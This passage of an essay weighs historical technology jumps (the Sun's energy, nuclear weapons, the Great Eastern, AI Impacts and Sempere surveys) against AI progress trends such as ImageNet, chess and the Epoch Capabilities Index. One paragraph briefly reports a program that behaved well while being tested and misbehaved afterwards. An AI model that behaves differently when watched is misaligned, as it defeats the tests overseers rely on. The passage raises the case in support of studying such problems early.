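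The gradualist thinks the Sun may be just a huge ball of gas, heated as gravity squeezes it. The idea was respectable, and Scientific American's *Gravitation the Origin of the Heat of the Sun* defends a version of it. If the gradualist is right, imitating the Sun would mean piling up enormous amounts of gas, which people could do only gradually. The catastrophist answers with the physicist Lord Kelvin's calculation that contraction could keep the Sun shining for only some millions of years. The Earth is much older than that, so the Sun must have another source of energy.

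We can repeat the calculation with modern figures. The Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If it consisted of hydrogen and oxygen, the best ordinary chemical mixture, it would burn out in less than 3,000 years. For contraction, treating the Sun as a ball of even density:

energy released = 3/5 × gravitational constant × mass² ÷ radius

This comes to about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for 19 million years.

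The catastrophist could even have estimated how powerful the unknown source had to be. In 1859, Charles Darwin guessed that erosion had taken some 300 million years to wear down the Weald, a district of southern England, though he later withdrew the figure. If the Sun had shone at its present strength for all that time, then:

energy per kilogram = power × time ÷ mass ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² joules

That is more than 400,000 times the energy of TNT. The result is remarkable for having come from a hillside and a thermometer seventy years before the bomb, but it depends on the age of the Earth.

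Kelvin reasoned in the opposite direction. He trusted the physics and concluded that the Sun and the Earth were probably young, though he allowed that there might be unknown sources of energy. The essay *Newton's System of the World and Comets* calls his comments on the Sun's age well-reasoned but wrong. It also discusses an older answer, that comets falling into the Sun might refuel it. The gradualist of 1870 accepts the catastrophist's logic in the end but doubts Kelvin's calculation. He would have done better to doubt the age of the Earth, because the calculation was sound for a Sun powered by gravity.

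One reply to the dialogue points out that the Sun's existence doesn't show that anyone could release its energy in a burst, because its power density is very low. Each kilogram of the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts on average, several thousand times less than a kilogram of a resting human body. The Sun was therefore weak evidence that a bomb was possible, though it was good evidence of a vast store of energy. The bombs of 1945 also used a different process, splitting heavy nuclei, whereas the Sun fuses light ones.

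In another reply, the dialogue's author explains that the Sun stands for human intelligence and ordinary explosives stand for machine-learning algorithms. Readers are supposed to forget that nuclear weapons exist and ask which side argued better from what people knew at the time. The catastrophist's case for AI would be:

1. Human brains can do things that present AI systems cannot.
2. Brains must therefore use some principle that present systems lack.
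3. Researchers may discover that principle.
4. It would be a coincidence if the first system to use it were only about as capable as the best existing ones.
5. AI will therefore probably make a sudden leap.

A difference in ability is much weaker evidence of a difference in principle for brains and AI than it was for the Sun. Kelvin's calculations showed that neither chemical reactions nor contraction could have powered an old Sun, but nobody has a similar calculation showing that a larger or better-trained version of present AI could never match a brain. Gradualists can also explain why humans have achieved so much more than chimpanzees. Human brains may have passed a threshold that let people build on one another's knowledge, and the knowledge they accumulated could explain the rest of the gap. In his 2021 answers, Alexander leaned towards scale as the explanation. He thought that human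 brains were remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, so a basic learning system might become human-like as it grew. The exceptions were motivation and attention, which he thought were most likely to need a real change of paradigm.

The claim about coincidence is also doubtful. The first version of a new technology is unlikely to match the old one exactly, but it may start out worse, as guns did. Lasers are a more recent example. They can produce much purer and more concentrated light than any lamp, but the first ones, in 1960, had few practical uses.

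### Possibility, mechanism, date and remedy

People can know that a danger is possible without knowing how it would arise, when it will come or what would reduce it. The table compares the people in the two debates, physicists in 1939 and AI researchers today on each of these four kinds of knowledge.

| | Is it possible? | How would it work? | When? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed engineer, 1400 | Lucky guess | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
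| Practical engineer, 1400 | Yes | Known | Roughly | Known |
| Catastrophist, 1870 | Reasonable inference | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Physicists, 1939 | Yes, though some thought it impractical | Known in outline | Unknown | Partly known |
| AI researchers, 2026 | Probably | Partly known | Disputed | Partly known |

After the discovery of radioactivity, scientists knew that atoms contained nuclear energy. In a book on radium quoted by Today in Science History, the chemist Frederick Soddy compares a chemist's surprise at radium to that of an architect who learns that bricks could be used as an explosive incomparably stronger than dynamite. Today in Science History also quotes a 1931 article in which Winston Churchill wrote that nuclear energy was at least a million times more powerful than molecular energy, and that scientists did not doubt its existence but lacked "the match to set the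 bonfire alight".

He added that turning the hydrogen in a pound of water into helium would drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. This is about right, since the fusion would release some 32 trillion joules and the engine would use 24 trillion. But he also wrote that combining the electrons in hydrogen with its nuclei would give 120 times as much energy. Physicists now know that this absorbs energy. Few readers in 1931 could have told which of the two ideas would lead to a weapon.

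By early 1939, after the discovery of fission, Meitner and Frisch could use the masses of atoms to calculate how much energy it released. The pieces of a split nucleus together weigh less than the original by about a fifth of the mass of a proton, and Einstein's E = mc² gives the energy equivalent to that difference. Anyone could have learned far more about the coming weapon from this calculation than from the history of explosives.

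Even so, physicists in 1939 didn't know what would help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. In one of them, Katja Grace examines Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret and to warn politicians, and finds that he had limited or ambiguous success. His campaign for secrecy probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. But his warning to Roosevelt helped start the American bomb project.

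After the war, people who understood the mechanism still could not agree on a remedy. Between 1944 and 1951, according to Zaidi and Dafoe in Hatz's review, the great powers seriously discussed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

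The human brain shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, but not that a machine can. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists the possibility of non-biological intelligence among three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from those who don't. The brain also doesn't show that anything far more intelligent than a human is possible, though few people have offered a reason to think evolution reached the maximum.

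AI researchers know more about the mechanism than the alarmed engineer did, because they can experiment on existing systems, while the engineer had no miniature nuclear weapon to study. Alexander mentions a program that learned to recognise when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the tests and misbehaved again afterwards. He would rather researchers study such problems in small programs than first encounter them in one that controls weapons.

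Preparation also doesn't always require a detailed picture of the future. In Alexander's example, programmers around 1970 could have seen that storing only two digits of the year would eventually cause trouble, even though they could not have foreseen the computers of 2000. Writing four digits would have saved a great deal of later work. This is a good counterexample to the claim that early preparation is useless, but an unusually favourable one, because the programmers could know the exact date of the problem and had an easy remedy.

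Nobody knows when AI might cause a catastrophe. Alexander quoted estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2021 that gave a 25% chance of a horrendous global catastrophe this century, and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened. This implies about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI. A risk of that size can justify research without justifying a claim that catastrophe is near, but people sometimes confuse the two. A reader called DYoshida complained about people who describe AGI as imminent, argue only that even a small risk deserves study when challenged, and then go back to describing it as imminent.

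Whether AI researchers are more like the physicists of 1939 or the catastrophist of 1870 depends largely on which kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. If dangerous AI is a further development of language models, researchers can already study much of the mechanism. If it uses a method nobody has found yet, as Steven Byrnes expects, experiments on today's systems may help little, and Dionysus's argument is much stronger.

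Toby Ord, another author in Hatz's review, draws a lesson from nuclear history that is almost the opposite of Dionysus's. Soviet spies got ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Ord infers that secrecy would not keep the leading AI developer far ahead of its rivals, so the developer would have little time for safety research at the end. He therefore rejects proposals to postpone that research until just before powerful AI arrives.

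### Alexander's objection

*Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of an argument like Dionysus's. The argument is that governments regulate cigarettes because cigarettes may do more harm than good, and AI may do so too, so governments should regulate AI. Cigarettes are a convenient comparison because hardly anyone disputes regulating them. The dispute is therefore about whether AI is similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways, and a vivid story about cigarettes doesn't help settle that.

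Alexander objects to Dionysus and Deiseach that our conclusion about whether to worry about AI depends on whether we compare it to cases where people would have been right to worry or cases where they would have been wrong. He agrees that a Byzantine had no reason to fear that fireworks would soon lead to nuclear bombs. But he says the Byzantine should have worried about giant cannon and rebuilt the city's defences, instead of worrying that fireworks would keep him awake or explode in his face.

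The Byzantine example can therefore support either side. People should prepare for superintelligence if today's AI problems are like noisy fireworks and superintelligence is like the Ottoman cannon, but not if today's problems are like the cannon and superintelligence is like the atomic bomb. Alexander jokes that perhaps everyone should worry only about medium-term risks, so that each of us can compare people with nearer worries to Byzantines afraid of fireworks, and people with more distant worries to Byzantines afraid of nuclear bombs.

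His objection defeats the Constantinople story as an argument on its own. AI researchers today may still be as ignorant as the alarmed engineer, which is the claim the story illustrates. Someone could support that claim directly by listing what researchers would need to know and showing that they don't know it. The two-part test for analogies also requires this, since the engineer's ignorance made his committee useless. But once someone has shown that AI researchers are equally ignorant, the story adds little.

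### Choosing the case to fit the conclusion

Other writers also choose their analogies from the whole history of technology. Bhide (2024), who writes on innovation, thinks AI is more like telephony or vaccines, which evolved slowly through the work of many people, than like nuclear weapons. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds a recurring pattern of wonder, then fear, then harmful laws in response to new technologies, from the printing press and the lift to ChatGPT. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes nuclear war as the template for later fears of catastrophe, but also calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

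Each of these comparisons may be fair for some purpose, but none establishes which group AI belongs to. If nuclear weapons are unique, we can't estimate from that single case how often a technology becomes that dangerous. The groups are also not clearly separated. Bhide counts aeroplanes among the gradual technologies, but they can fit in either group because of the Atlantic flight of 1919.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for risk, to the Industrial Revolution for economic change, and to fifty years of computing for continuity. This avoids relying on one favourite case and specifies how each case is supposed to resemble AI. But someone still has to decide what to do when the cases support different conclusions, as nuclear weapons and personal computers do on whether governments should restrict access.

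Hindsight adds another bias. The dialogue asks readers to ignore the existence of nuclear weapons, but it uses the Sun as its example because the Sun really does run on nuclear energy. A person in 1870 faced many unsolved puzzles and had no way to know that the puzzle of the Sun's energy would lead to a weapon. One commenter on the dialogue notes that a nineteenth-century catastrophist could have made a similar argument for personal jetpacks or routine travel to Mars and been wrong.

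The predictions that people still remember are also a biased sample. Suppose people made a hundred alarming predictions about inventions in 1900, and five came true. If historians still tell all five of those stories but only five of the other ninety-five, their readers will think these predictions come true half the time. Someone who reads mainly about foolish panics will underestimate how often such predictions come true.

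In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled and derived a law of acceleration for technology, which he later extended to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That did not happen, though someone who expects takeoff soon might call it a near miss. Few people remember the prediction, which would probably be better known in writing about AI if it had come true.

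A base rate is less open to these biases if the researcher defines the reference class before looking at the outcomes and includes the dull cases. Critics can then inspect the choice and suggest cases the researcher missed.

### When an analogy needs little resemblance

*Analogy bank for AI safety* refers readers to Matthew Barnett's criticism of AI analogies, and warns that an audience can mistake an illustration for the basis for a conclusion. An illustration can still be useful. Training an AI might be compared to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be affectionate when young and dangerous when grown. That one example is enough to show that good behaviour now does not guarantee good behaviour later. It doesn't show that AI will probably turn out badly, because a golden retriever, which usually stays friendly, would be just as good a comparison unless somebody explains why AI is more like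 a chimpanzee.

The Sun and the brain are among the better examples when used in this limited way. In 1870, an old Earth would have shown that some process in the Sun released far more energy than chemistry could. The human brain shows that general intelligence can exist in about a kilogram and a half of matter. Both are facts about what nature allows, and they hold whether inventors usually progress in jumps or small steps.

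Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on similar grounds. Many of the works in the review use it for purposes that don't require close similarity. They use it to find concepts for describing competition between states, warn of policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The comparison can also be useful where the two technologies differ. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, whereas AI is digital and hard to detect, so a scheme that worked for nuclear weapons may fail for AI.

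One of the studies Hatz describes, by Stafford and colleagues, combines selected features of the nuclear arms race with features of patent races. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The result may be wrong for AI, but a critic can say which assumption to change, which is harder to do with the analogy of an engineer on a soapbox.

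The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls it somewhat odd to consult history about a radically new technology, since by definition nothing like it has existed before, but he looks for historical examples anyway. People who avoid such examples still need some basis for their expectations. Someone who expects AI's recent progress to continue for another ten years is comparing the next decade with the last one. That may well be a closer comparison than gunpowder, but it also needs an argument that the causes of past progress will continue.

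## What the historical cases share and where they differ

People who use history to argue about AI often rely on one technology, so the table compares ten cases. "New principle" means the device worked differently from the previous record holder. The jump sizes come from AI Impacts and are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Case | New principle? | Jump? | Measure | Proposed cause |
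|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns, from about 1350 | Yes | No | Score combining speed, range, shot weight and rate of fire | None needed: guns started below bows and improved while in use |
| Breech-loading rifles, 1770s to 1840s | No | None found | Shots per minute | None needed: other guns already fired as fast |
| Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Yes | 2,085 years | Speed of a short message | Threshold: the cable had to reach the other side |
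| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | No | About 400 years, or 11 to 13 | Ship size | Unusual demand: one engineer's ambition |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | Yes | Almost none | Distance flown | Low effort, as the reason powered flight itself came suddenly |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | No | 227 years | Height reached | Unusual demand: a weapon to frighten a city |
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | Yes | 351 years | Speed of crossing | Threshold: range |
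| V-2 rocket, 1942 | Yes | 120 years | Height reached | New principle, and demand for a substitute for a banned gun |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | About 7,000 years | Energy per kilogram | New physics |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Yes | About 500 years | Speed of crossing | Threshold: range, which requires speed |

A new principle and a jump can occur together or separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The jumps also had different causes, but in each case people either couldn't set intermediate records or had little reason to. No energy source lay between chemical and nuclear explosives. Crossing half the Atlantic was useless, and there was little demand for a ship twice the normal size or a gun with half the range of the Paris Gun. Handguns faced no such obstacle, because soldiers used weak guns and gunsmiths improved them.

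The V-2 is the least certain of the jumps. Grace leaves it out of her list of robust ones because earlier records were sparse and the Paris Gun had just disrupted the trend. Neither weapon counts if we include only heights that people have reached. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one jump of more than ten years since 1800, Yuri Gagarin's flight of 1961, which was 23 years ahead of the trend. In 1968, Apollo 8 took its crew more than a thousand times as far from the Earth as Gagarin had gone, but by then the trend was so steep that this was only five years ahead.

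### A ship five times too big

The *Great Eastern* is the clearest case of a jump without a new principle. It had steam engines and sails, like other ships of the time, but weighed about five times as much as any of them. On many measures of size, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there were never enough of them, so its owners ran it across the Atlantic, where faster ships outcompeted it. They never filled its holds, lost money for years and sold it in 1864.

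Grace finds no better explanation for the Great Eastern (1858) than that Brunel thought it was a good idea. How many years ahead of the trend the ship was depends heavily on the curve used for the trend. The jump is small if the curve is the hyperbola that the Royal Navy's largest ships had been following, but that hyperbola reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Growth seems to have stalled instead.

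A builder who is willing to lose money can far exceed the previous size record using existing methods. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, leaves many record ships and buildings out of his class of major advances because the methods and materials already existed and somebody had the means and desire to build them. The Paris Gun may be a similar case. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but that nobody wanted one because it gave up accuracy and explosive power for distance. A company could produce the same kind of jump in the size of AI models by spending far more on one model than anyone had before, but that model might not be much more useful than earlier ones.

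### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The *Great Eastern* is one of ten events that AI Impacts counts as robust jumps of more than a century. Its researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology (Grace gives 37 in her introduction and 38 in her summary). They also found five robust jumps of 10 to 100 years and 48 departures from trends too unclear to be sure of.

Six of the ten large jumps are in the table above: the first telegraph cable, the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun, the Atlantic flight, the atomic bomb and the R-7. The other four are:

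- **The Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC.** The tallest structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres in some seven thousand years. This one was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres.
- **The second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866.** It was far faster than the first, which had failed within weeks.
- **The George Washington Bridge, 1931.** Its main span was nearly twice as long as any before it. Its designer relied on a theory, not yet confirmed, that a long, heavy deck needs less stiffening than engineers had assumed.
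- **A new superconductor, 1987.** Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The warmest known one worked at about 35 kelvin (−238 °C), and the new one at more than 90.

By a rough count, four of the ten cases (the first cable, the Atlantic flight, the bomb and the R-7) used a different method from earlier records. The second cable and the superconductor were early improvements on new methods. The *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the bridge extended familiar methods. The pyramid could count either way, because it was the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt.

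The superconductor case also shows that a ceiling derived from an accepted theory can be a mistake about how far the theory applies. Physicists took a Nobel Prize-winning theory from 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The ceramic that first reached that temperature, in 1986, was only slightly better than earlier materials and surprised people mainly because of the theory. The next year, a related ceramic superconducted at three times that temperature. The theoretical speed limit for powder guns has held up much better.

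### How 0.1% and 14% fit together

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any one year. Yet these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

The two figures are compatible because the jumps were rare but very big. For example, if three trends each cover 333 years and only one has a large jump, that is one jump in about a thousand years, or 0.1% a year. If that jump supplies 42% of its trend's progress and the other two trends are smooth, the average share of progress from jumps is 14%. The real figures are close to this, since about a third of the trends had a large jump and those trends made 38% of their progress that way.

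The yearly figure of 0.1% is the starting point for estimating whether next year will bring a jump. To estimate whether a technology will pass a particular level in a jump, whenever it gets there, the 14% is the better starting point. For AI, that level might be human performance at some task. Using the yearly figure for that question would make a jump look far less likely than the survey suggests.

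The yearly figure is also the less stable of the two. It weights each trend equally, regardless of how long its record is. When AI Impacts instead pools the years of all the trends, the rate of jumps falls to about 0.02%, because a few records include many thousands of years with hardly any data.

### Which measures jump

Jumps were much more common on some kinds of measure than on others. AI Impacts distinguishes measures of performance and overall value from measures of features, which are good to have but not the main point of an activity. The table includes jumps of every size, whether or not they were robust.

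| Type of measure | Example | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | Price of books | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

A likely reason is that designers can trade one feature for another. Brunel could make a ship longer by accepting that it would lose money, but a measure of overall value would have included the loss. None of the survey's three measures of value showed a jump. This is weak evidence that value grows gradually, because three measures chosen at random from the survey would all lack a jump about 11% of the time. Grace adds that value was particularly hard to measure, so her team may have missed some jumps.

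Four of the ten large events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a technology counts only once it can make the whole trip. Jumps have not obviously become more frequent. Of the nine robust jumps since 1900, including those equal to less than a century of progress at the earlier rate, seven happened by 1960.

Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Grace counts 15 trends in which the growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

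Part of the connection may come from the method of measurement, since a sharp enough change in growth rate will nearly always count as a jump against the old trend, even if nothing sudden happens. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. One year of steady progress at the new rate equals almost 14 years at the old one, so it counts as a jump of nearly 13 years.

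### A fairer sample

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps and offered rewards for good suggestions, so its 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. But its researchers also found many jumps where they weren't particularly looking for them, and Grace came to think jumps are more common than she had believed.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't looking for discontinuities. He read about each technology and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He found 12 big discontinuities, 9 medium and 11 small, though he was unsure about 13 of these 32. The other 18 technologies probably had none. The big ones were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

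Twelve in fifty is 24%. Sempere assumed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found that the survey had also examined seven of Sempere's big cases. Three of those seven were large, robust jumps. At that rate, about five of the twelve would pass, so the assumption looks reasonable, though seven cases is a very small sample.

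The classification itself is open to several objections:

- **Quick judgements.** Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own impressions, and admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. One reader corrected his claim that the Persian calendar needs no leap days.
- **Overlapping cases.** He counts rockets and spaceflight separately, although spaceflight came from rockets. He also calls the car a big discontinuity and the internal combustion engine none, which shows how much depends on where one technology ends and another begins.
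- **Categories of different breadth.** A broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, but medium jumps were almost three times as common in the broad ones.
- **The observer's position.** Another reader argued that almost anything looks continuous to somebody who digs through enough archives. Progress in large ships was perhaps gradual for shipbuilders, but it was not gradual for the Aztecs.

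Sempere replied to the last objection that he had not treated any jump as gradual progress. Engineers made several versions of radar during the Second World War, each better than the one before, but he still counted radar as a jump because progress was so fast. He thought AI Impacts was too strict, because requiring robust trends excludes jumps that probably happened but were poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

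Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Technologies that had a big jump took 88 years on average to reach it, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This is about 1% a year, and if one technology in ten ever has a large, robust jump, the chance for any given technology is about 0.1% a year. The match with AI Impacts' figure depends heavily on the starting date. If Sempere counts from the first mention of each technology, the average wait is 1,055 years and the yearly rate is about twelve times lower.

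### What usually happens around a major advance

A count of jumps doesn't describe how new technologies develop before and after them. Korzekwa worked on the AI Impacts survey and noticed four patterns:

1. **The first version is nearly always terrible.** The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication.
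2. **Progress then speeds up.** Speeds across the Atlantic doubled in about 300 years under sail and in about 50 under steam, and aircraft then doubled them twice in less than 40.
3. **Lesser-known advances come shortly before.** Doctors already had a drug for bacterial infections, known as the "magic bullet", before penicillin. Explosive flashes brighter than any arc lamp came before the laser.
4. **Experts disagree until the end.** Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project thought the bomb would fail completely.

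The first pattern is compatible with the large jumps because a terrible device can be far ahead on one measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore two thousand years ahead of the trend only for short messages. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane crossed the Atlantic faster than any liner in 1919, but it crash-landed on arrival and was much less comfortable than a ship.

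On the fourth pattern, Korzekwa distinguishes uncertainty from confusion. The scientists who developed penicillin disagreed about how stable it was and whether it would work as a treatment, but they agreed that the fungus made a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. In his view, people in this position mostly knew what they didn't know. One reader suggested the aeroplane as another example of disagreement, because experts were still arguing about how birds soar when it was invented. Korzekwa replied that flight might count against his distinction, because he had the impression that everyone in 1903 was confused about it, not just uncertain.

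If Korzekwa is right about the fourth pattern, disagreement among AI researchers about whether language models can become AGI is weak evidence of how near AGI is. Experts also disagree about technologies that never work, and he did not compare how often they disagree about those with how often they disagree about technologies that do work.

He puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. If the four are equally reliable and independent, each has about an 84% chance of being mostly right. He gives computer chips as a counterexample to the second pattern, because they improved remarkably smoothly through several changes of technology. The third pattern may only reflect that nearly all technology was speeding up between 1700 and 1950.

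Readers objected that Korzekwa's cases came largely from the search for jumps in technological progress, so they have a clear first version. Guns, computers and mobile phones have no clear first version, and AI may not either. AI might be more like large ships and buildings, where people mostly scale up what already exists. Korzekwa thought the objection about selection was basically right. He thought the comparison with buildings was less likely to hold, because the AI abilities that worry people are much more valuable than height.

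### Why the first laser was weak and the first bomb was not

The atomic bomb is the main exception to the pattern of terrible first versions. Korzekwa's explanation is that the Manhattan Project's scientists needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials. He thinks they would otherwise probably have started with a test device that was useless as a weapon. When a reader objected that the need for a critical mass ruled this out, Korzekwa replied that he meant a device too large and heavy to drop, not one with a weak explosion.

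His better argument is a comparison with the laser. He says lasers had at least as great an advantage in basic physics over other lamps as nuclear weapons had over chemical explosives, yet the first laser was of little use because researchers could build a poor one cheaply and improve it later. The Hiroshima bomb, he says, used about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, so nobody wanted to spend that much on a crude first version.

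Whether the first device is a great leap therefore depends both on how much better its principle is and on whether a weak version is cheap enough to build. AI developers can usually test a new method on a small model before paying for a large one, which makes AI more like the laser. The comparison would fail for a method that does nothing useful until it runs at enormous scale.

### Using the base rate for AI

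These counts suggest that a technology about which we know nothing else has somewhere between an 8% and 32% chance of a large, robust jump, though selection inflates the upper end. Technology therefore sometimes improves in large jumps, but a revolutionary technology does not normally arrive with one. AI Impacts separately estimates that the default chance of any particular jump on the way to AGI is quite low. It finds the arguments that AGI is different unconvincing but not decisively wrong.

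A forecaster who wants a more exact figure must choose what kind of measure to use, and that choice can affect the result more than the rest of the calculation. In the survey, 13 of 16 product features (81%) had some jump, compared with 7 of 22 other measures (32%). An AI's score on one narrow test is arguably more like a product feature, such as the size of a ship. The survey has almost no evidence on measures like the economic value of AI.

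A forecaster also has to choose the measure before making the forecast. If fifty independent measures of AI each have a 10% chance of jumping, the chance that at least one will jump is over 99%. Someone who predicts "a jump in AI" and chooses the measure afterwards will therefore almost certainly find one that jumped.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress causes another problem in a fast-moving field. The Atlantic flight was only about four times as fast as the liners, but liners had improved so slowly that this equalled 351 years of progress. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI's algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be a gain of about 59,000 times, and a hundred-year jump about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times. A large jump by AI Impacts' definition is therefore practically impossible, but a hundredfold gain overnight could still change the world,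 even though it would count as only about four years of progress.

People care about jumps partly because of their possible consequences. According to AI Impacts, a jump makes it easier for one company or country to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and for a single system's release to matter enormously. The base rate measures how often jumps happen, not how often these consequences follow. The *Great Eastern*, for example, gave its owners no lead over competitors, and the first telegraph cable failed within weeks.

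Sempere started from a base rate of about 10% and raised it to a 30% chance that AI will have a large, robust jump. If it does, he put the chance of the jump happening in any given year at perhaps 2%. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way. Two-thirds of the 30% therefore comes from his view of AI and one-third from the history of technology. A critic could check whether AI has any of the causes behind the earlier jumps, such as a threshold that makes partial success worthless or a weak version that is too expensive to build.

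## Whether AI's own record shows jumps

We can measure AI's own record in the same way as the records for ships and explosives. The main difficulty is that AI's record is short. The best systems soon get nearly everything right on most tests, so few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend.

### Image recognition and chess

AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends included two in AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. One was image recognition, where many people date the rise of deep learning to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet got 16.4% of the labels wrong, while every other program since the contest began in 2010 had got at least 25% wrong.

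The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet improved on the 2011 winner by 9.4 points, or nearly four years of progress at that rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Percentage points are arguably the wrong unit, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm of the error rate, which makes the jump four years, and the reciprocal, which makes it six.

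These figures rest on one year of earlier progress. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, the three-year jump would have been more than six years. Because the error rate can't fall below zero, no 2012 result on this measure could have counted as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. Even a program that labelled every photograph correctly would have been less than ten years ahead of the straight-line trend.

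Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by their results against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from that trend was a jump of four years' worth of progress in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program took the lead. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, although IBM's Deep Blue looked sudden to the public when it beat the world champion in 1997. Progress in Go was probably less smooth, if Paul Christiano is right that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

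### A jump of two years

Most arguments about AGI concern general ability, and tests of a single skill reveal little about it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, drawing on more than fifty tests. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the tests. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

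In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024. That is a rise of 3.0 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The better of the two, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Using the same formula as for the older technologies:

size of jump = (136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.0 years

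OpenAI's next reasoning model, o1, reached 142.7 in December 2024, another 1.7 years of progress at the old rate. This was the second jump in a row, so by AI Impacts' rule a new, faster trend began there. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than about 3 points, but the records came quickly. Epoch AI puts the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

The faster growth after o1-mini raised the record much more than o1-mini's jump did. Had growth stayed at 3.0 points a year, the record would have been about 136 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 by then. The jump accounts for about 6 of the nearly 27 points of difference, and the faster growth accounts for the rest. High-temperature superconductors had a similar history, with one large step at the start of a much steeper trend.

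### How the baseline changes the answer

Two years is only one of several defensible estimates of the jump's size. The table gives its size relative to five versions of the earlier trend.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Size of o1-mini's jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Leading non-reasoning models, including some released after o1-mini | 6 | 11 months |
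| Epoch AI's estimate for the years before April 2024 | 8 | 7 months |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, in an earlier edition of the index | 5.5 | 5 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February to June 2024) | 11.4 | 4 months |

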